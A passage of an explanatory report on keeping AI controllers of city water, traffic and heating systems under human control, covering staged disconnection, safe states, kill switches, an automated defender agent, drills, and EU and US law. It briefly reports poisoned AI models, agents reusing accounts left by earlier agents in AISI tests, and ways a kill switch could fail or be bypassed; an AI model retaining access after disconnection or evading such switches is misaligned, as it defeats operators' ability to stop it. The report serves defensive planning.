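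7. Reconnect in stages, one site or service at a time. The AI gets its readings back first, then permission to advise, and only later permission to command.

The order should change when minutes matter. For example, a worker standing beside a filling sewage chamber should start the pump before phoning the control room.

The Polish heating plant case supports taking the early steps, since the attackers were still in the plant's network during the repairs and could have undone them. The repairs also destroyed evidence. The staff understandably put restoring the plant first in late December, but copying a program before overwriting it may take only a few minutes.

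Operators tend to trust backups too much. The attackers in Lviv had access for nine months before they struck, so a backup from the previous week could have contained their changes. A poisoned AI model is harder to restore, because even the copy that the utility originally approved may be bad. The utility might have to run without the AI until it has cleaned the data and trained a new model.

An operator can isolate its systems gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary electricity company that first disables remote access for people working from home, then remote access from its own offices, then every connection between its operational and office systems. Next it cuts the less important links to other operational networks, and finally it isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step and keeps a paper copy of the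 plan, which is sensible because a digital copy might be on a server that has been disconnected.

Hidden dependencies can prevent this from working. According to the agency, operational systems often rely on office networks for services such as shared logins, storage and clocks. Neighbouring traffic signals can stay coordinated without a central computer if their clocks agree, but once isolation removes the common time source, the clocks drift and the timing offsets between junctions drift with them.

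John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in The IT Nerd, objects that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems, and that people who write such guidance often don't know what these systems look like. The agencies concede that a widely spread network may have to keep using a telephone company's lines, and they recommend strong encryption there. ProcessOnline's *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* adds that an operator can't improvise three months of disconnection during an incident, because it requires knowing beforehand which equipment is essential and how it is connected.

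Equipment may be easier to attack when it is reconnected than it was before it was disconnected. Isolated computers miss security updates, and staff who can't use the network carry files in on USB drives, which may be infected.

### A safe state for each service

"Off" is rarely the right answer for a public service.

| Equipment | Usual safe state | When to choose something else |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Each junction runs an approved fixed plan from its own cabinet | If the cabinet's controller is suspect, use flashing lights and police |
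| Supply pumps | Local level or pressure switches start and stop them | If the water may be contaminated, stop them |
| Sewage and storm pumps | Keep pumping under float switches | If the next station has failed, slow down or divert the flow |
| Gates and dam valves | Hold position while a worker watches the water level | If the tide turns or the river rises, move the gate by a written local rule |
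| Hot-water heating | Keep the water moving at a temperature based on the weather outside | If a pipe has burst, stop the pumps for that branch |
| Steam | Local boiler controls hold normal pressure | If pressure or boiler water is at a dangerous level, cut off the fuel |

Gates are the hardest case because leaving a gate in position is safe only until the water level changes. For a tidal gate, a city needs a rule based on the water levels on both sides, and someone at the gate who can read those levels without the AI.

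Cutting off the fuel to a steam system protects the boiler, but customers lose heat and the mains begin to fill with condensed water. Staff should therefore cut the fuel only when the boiler is in danger.

### Why cutting all the power may be dangerous

If people cut the power to all the city equipment they believe an AI has taken over, they would cause the outage the attacker wanted in most of these services. Signals without batteries would go dark, sewage pumps would stop, and a motorised gate would stay wherever the AI had last put it.

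A power cut would also put boilers at risk, because the pumps that feed them water would stop, while a furnace burning solid fuel stays hot for some time after its fans stop. Good designs allow for this, so it shouldn't destroy a well-kept boiler, but it would needlessly use up a layer of protection. The staff would also lose their screens, some of their phones, and any evidence held only in the computers' memory.

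Turning everything back on is also slow, as Spain found in 2025. Cutting the power makes sense for a single machine that is the danger, such as a pump about to burst a pipe. Most such machines already have a red button beside them to do this.

### The case for a kill switch

Gartner (2026) recommends an override, often called a kill switch. Its main advantage is that people can use it without understanding why the AI is misbehaving.

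The name is misleading for a city. A good switch would end the AI's authority and hand the equipment to ordinary automation, and the pumps would keep running. How readily people should use it depends on what happens afterwards. It is worth using when:

chance that the AI is compromised × cost of waiting > cost of a needless switch-off

Suppose that waiting to disconnect the AI would cost a town $200,000 if the AI is draining the tank. If the switch moves the pumps to a fixed schedule that adds $500 to the electricity bill, the operator should use it whenever the chance that the AI is draining the tank is above 0.25% (500 ÷ 200,000). If the switch stops the pumps and a needless stop costs $50,000, the threshold rises to 25%. An operator who is suspicious but has no proof would therefore use a switch that keeps the pumps running, but hesitate to use one that stops them.

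If switching to the fallback causes little disruption, the operator on duty should be able to disconnect the AI alone, without asking a manager or the supplier. Reconnecting it is riskier and can wait until two people agree. Neither the AI's account nor anyone whose access runs through the AI should be able to control the switch.

People could also abuse the switch. An angry employee could turn off a district's adaptive signals at rush hour, much as the two Los Angeles engineers sabotaged that city's signals in 2006. A switch that works over the internet gives attackers another login to steal. In the July 2026 attacks, intruders changed the passwords on controllers, and attackers could change the password on a remote switch just before it was needed. A switch held by the supplier is worse, because one stolen account could disconnect the AI for every customer. A physical switch in the control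 room, which breaks the connection itself, avoids most of these problems but needs someone in the room.

The switch might also fail to disconnect anything. In another 2026 SANS survey, respondents said that 26% of their operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and they were unsure about another 26%. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) explains that such a deployment typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment supplier, and that none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. A utility may therefore leave a connection in place because it doesn't know about it. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect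 physical processes, safety systems or continuity. Two security suppliers sponsored that survey, although the result reflects poorly on their customers.

Staff may also need the failed network to reach the switch. Help Net Security's *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (2026) reports on an Opengear survey of 514 technology and security chiefs. Among the better-prepared ones, 93% were confident that they could isolate compromised systems during an incident, but only 15% could get secure access to their equipment right away if the main network went down. Opengear sells the separate connections that would solve this, and the survey wasn't about city utilities. Still, if staff can reach a pumping station only through the network they have just cut, somebody has to drive there.

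Some of a general-purpose agent's access could remain after it is disconnected. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Besides blocking an agent's official account, staff should therefore look for anything it created while it had access.

### Response at machine speed

The strongest objection to relying on people is that they are too slow. In one laboratory test, a model got from the outer perimeter to the control zone in 16 minutes, and people can take longer than that to begin responding. Edgard Capdevielle, who heads Nozomi Networks, which sells security products, says defenders need AI to keep pace with attackers who use it. Jamie Moles of ExtraHop, which also sells security products, says in ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* that a well-trained model can do in seconds what takes a human analyst hours.

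*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defender of this kind, built by researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They made a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time, and trained an agent on the recorded traffic.

In each interval, the agent sees only six counts of the data packets moving around the network. From these it estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or it can reset one supervisory computer, one of the tank processes, or every computer in the supervisory and control parts of the network at once. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new address.

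The best version kept 500 running guesses about the state of the network and did almost as well as a comparison agent that could see everything. But it relied on a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender wouldn't have. The researchers didn't test other networks or other kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for future work.

For a city, that is the most important omission. A reset can briefly interrupt the process, and an intruder who learned what triggers it could cause damage by provoking repeated resets. An AI that can restart a town's water tanks is itself a controller, so it needs limits as strict as those on the AI it guards against.

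Bainbridge had already partly accepted the objection. She argued that when a failure develops too quickly for a person to think it through, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the potential harm is unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built. Her argument supports float switches and relief valves at least as much as it supports an AI defender. Software could reasonably disconnect an AI controller automatically and return the pumps to a fixed schedule, since doing so by mistake would do little harm. Rebooting live equipment, opening a gate or isolating a whole waterworks should wait for a person unless there are only seconds to act.

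### What a drill can measure

Drills could replace much of the guesswork with numbers. A utility could put a false but harmless reading on a training display without warning and time how long the shift takes to question it. It could use the kill switch on an ordinary day and check that the AI's commands stop, that the old setpoints return, and that the AI has no forgotten second connection. It could also run a pumping station by hand for a weekend and count the staff needed.

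Few organisations do this well. Only 14% of the leaders in the 2026 SANS survey reported routine technical tests. In tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imaginary incident, 83% required the office IT security team to take part, but only 58% required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant. Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey report, recommends testing at least once a year with those operators present. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, CISA also wants operators to practise replacing components and switching to manual control.

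Organisations that test every year and include industrial systems in their recovery plans seem better prepared. Among them, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are their own estimates, and well-funded organisations may be better at both testing and recovering.

Drills can cause the trouble they are meant to prevent, so operators tend to test one small part at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because a partial test may miss a dependency. A city could start with one pumping station on a dry spring morning and work up to a full shift with every AI disconnected, the main network off, and crews already at the sites.

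## Whether safeguards should be required by law

Few utilities run drills to test whether they can operate without an AI, and in most places no law requires them to. The advice on AI from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. The European Union has made some safeguards compulsory but has postponed the requirements. In the United States, very few laws cover AI that runs a city's equipment.

### When an AI controller is high-risk in Europe

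The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026 in an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component qualifies in either of two ways:

- By purpose: its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
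- By consequence: its failure would endanger people or property.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second route can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or improving efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

The EU's executive gives examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

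| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analysis that doesn't directly change the signals |
| Water | AI pressure sensor, or AI that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water | No example |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but can't act on them |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns | Demand forecasts, where other equipment handles safety |

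An EU city that copied Bangkok's signal system would therefore have a high-risk system, while one that used Google's advice the way Boston does probably wouldn't. Copenhagen's heating software is harder to classify because it resembles neither kind of example.

The Commission's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk category partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. Yet it treats AI that adjusts traffic signals as high-risk, although signals also have a separate safety device, the conflict monitor. The Commission mentions that a similar traffic system could cause a head-on collision between two flows of traffic, but a conflict monitor should prevent that. Its other example, gridlock that delays ambulances, is a better reason for the high-risk classification because the monitor can't prevent it.

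Two other kinds of controller fall outside the high-risk class. Software that only follows rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, so simple responsive signals like those in Aharoni's simulation wouldn't count. AI used solely for cybersecurity isn't a safety component, so a defensive agent like the one at KTH, which can reset the controls of a water tank, could also fall outside the class unless it qualifies under the consequence test.

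*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system in these services is high-risk only if a government has designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pump software could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town. Another directive, NIS2, may still require the town's utility to manage its cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, but it usually exempts small organisations.

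The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, before the July amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they make clear that a supplier can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding human involvement.

### What the EU duties require, and when

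Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not require a person to approve every command, so automatic control remains legal.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system has to cope with errors and faults, and a backup plan is one accepted way to do this. Where appropriate, it also needs protection against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to mislead it. Under Article 26, the operator has to monitor the system, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

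These articles omit important details. None of them requires a float switch, sets a minimum time that a utility must be able to run without the AI, or defines the safe state of a pump, which is usually to keep pumping. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail, and delays in writing them were one reason the EU postponed the duties.

The amendment postponed the duties for AI in road traffic, water, heating and electricity from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in certain regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to ERTICO, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

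A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole product line, so a supplier that has sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones afterwards. It is unclear how much retraining of a model would count as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this should cover many that cities run themselves.

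### What binds American cities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has no clear legal authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water utilities, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) by the security-policy specialists Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky. In 2023 the agency tried to impose such rules by reinterpreting existing regulations, but it dropped the effort after opposition from the water sector and legal challenges. It can still require utilities to assess their risks and keep an emergency plan, and it can address critical flaws in an emergency.

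Federal law requires those assessments and plans only from water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. About 45,000 systems serve 3,300 or fewer. Braham, where the July 2026 attackers stopped the treatment plant's pump, has about 1,700 residents, so its system is probably one of them.

City traffic departments have even fewer duties of this kind. A national manual sets binding standards for traffic signals, but it mainly covers what drivers and pedestrians see, such as the length of a yellow light. FHWA's 2014 security advice was voluntary. No federal law appears to limit how much control a city may give an AI over its signals.

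Montana is an exception among the states, but its requirement is weak. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The law requires this policy "after deploying the system", so a utility can switch the AI on first. It sets no deadline or penalty. It defines a critical system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define that phrase.

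The original bill in the Montana Legislature was much stronger. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review that plan every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators later removed the shutdown requirement. The Act's main purpose is to limit regulation. It allows state and local governments to restrict private computing only where necessary to serve a compelling interest, although it counts risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest.

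California's SB 833 would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) records that an Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, near the end of the two-year legislative session, which effectively killed it. The bill would have done little for most cities. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) describes duties for state agencies, not city utilities. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reports that Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 833, introduced a narrower bill in February 2026 that covers only electricity and gas.

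### Who pays when a safeguard is missing

The economic case for mandates is that a utility pays for a safeguard, but other people suffer much of the harm if it is missing. Suppose a separate float switch, an alarm and a yearly test cost $8,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious sewage flood from 2% to 1%. A flood would cost the utility $200,000 and residents $1.5 million.

utility's expected saving = 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 a year

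residents' expected saving = 1% × $1,500,000 = $15,000 a year

The safeguard is worth $17,000 a year, more than twice its cost, but a utility that counts only its own losses won't buy it. The argument for a legal requirement is weaker when the city owns the utility, because the residents pay for it and could vote for better protection, although they can't easily tell whether a pumping station has a second float switch.

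Water utilities show signs of underinvesting in cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues write that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene, though they take the figure from a senator's press release. They also argue that large and medium-sized utilities have not adopted the advanced protections that airlines, banks and nuclear plants use.

The case against mandates is that a small utility may be unable to comply. It may have no one with the necessary skills, and the residents the rule was meant to protect would end up paying any fine. Security also competes for money with replacing old pipes. The American Water Works Association (AWWA 2026) estimates that the critical needs of drinking-water utilities will cost $2.1 to $2.4 trillion over 25 years, or $84 to $96 billion a year.

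Compliance can also be risky, because securing an old system may require interrupting the service. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in The IT Nerd, thinks that much of the current advice is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that rules need to give operators a realistic way to improve.

Rules about AI can also go out of date quickly. The EU had to clarify a central definition before the duties that depend on it took effect. However, some rules should last longer than others. A list of approved software might be obsolete within a year, but the dropped Montana rule about regaining human control would make sense for any AI. Montana's surviving rule refers to the latest version of one of its frameworks, so it doesn't need amending for each new edition.

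These objections are better arguments for simple rules and public money than for having no rules. A mandate would give reluctant utilities an incentive to install the switch, which money alone wouldn't do. But a town of 1,700 people would still need the money to pay for an engineer.

### Proposals for US rules and funding

Most recent US proposals combine funding with some form of requirement. Kramer and colleagues proposed a five-part federal plan on 5 October 2026. It calls for stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones, and federal support for both. They consider a free security programme in Texas well-intentioned but say it doesn't address the underlying causes.

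A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered cybersecurity standards and provide $600 million a year. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 water systems, that is $12,000 each, far less than an engineer's salary. The money would go further if several small utilities shared one specialist.

AWWA also supports minimum requirements, although the sector opposed the EPA's attempt to impose them in 2023. AWWA wants an independent, non-governmental organisation to develop them under the EPA's oversight, so the sector may have objected partly to who would write the rules. People who run waterworks are more likely to write workable rules, but they also have a reason to keep the cost of compliance low. AWWA also wants Congress to renew cybersecurity grants for state and local governments and to expand a programme of specialists who travel between rural utilities.

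The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition made 18 recommendations on 17 November 2026 in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. According to The IT Nerd, the recommendations include stronger requirements for manufacturers to make products secure by design, protection for old equipment that can't be updated, and more money for operators that lack it. The coalition's founding members include Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, so some members could profit from this spending.

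Rules on manufacturers are one of the more practical proposals, though they go against some of the manufacturers' interests. One manufacturer can remove a default password from thousands of controllers that thousands of small utilities would otherwise each have to find and change. The EU already has such a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, for products with digital components. These rules mostly improve new equipment, so they would do little for controllers already in service.

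Both Kramer's plan and AWWA's proposed requirements concern water, so they would add no duties for traffic departments.

### A city buys an AI for its pumps

Suppose a city buys an AI that adjusts its pump setpoints to save electricity. Whether EU law classifies the AI as high-risk depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does it help to supply water? AI for drinking-water pumps does. AI for sewage pumps may not, since the Commission's sewage example involves an effect on drinking water. Sabotage like that in Maroochy Shire could therefore fall outside this category.
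2. Has the government designated the utility as a critical entity?
3. Would a failure endanger people? The AI's purpose is to save electricity, so it can qualify only through the consequences of a failure. If it could drain the town's tank or lower the pressure until groundwater seeped into the pipes, the answer should be yes. If separate float switches, alarms and stored water would prevent that, the supplier could argue that it is no.

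The third test is sensible because it depends on the protection beneath the AI. But the supplier normally classifies the product, often without knowing what protection each customer has. The supplier could also try to avoid the duties by claiming that its AI is an ordinary and necessary part of running the pumps, since the Act's preamble, quoted in RTR's *Risk levels of AI systems*, describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". The amended text on dangerous failures seems to count against this argument.

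| Where the city is | What the law requires for the pump AI |
|---|---|
| EU, all three answers are yes | Human oversight, robustness and logs from 2 December 2027, with later dates for some existing systems |
| EU, any answer is no | No high-risk duties in this category, though NIS2 may apply to the utility |
| US, more than 3,300 people served | A general risk assessment and emergency plan |
| US, 3,300 people or fewer | No federal assessment or plan |
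| Montana, any size | Also a risk management policy after the AI is running, if its decisions count as "consequential" |

A city can write safeguards into its contracts without waiting for a law. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes that European operators buying a system can require it to meet the EU's rules for high-risk AI, without revealing whether they are critical entities. An American city could similarly withhold payment until the supplier shows that staff can disconnect the AI without stopping the pumps. It could also require notice before each update. Small towns have less bargaining power, but several could buy together on the same terms.
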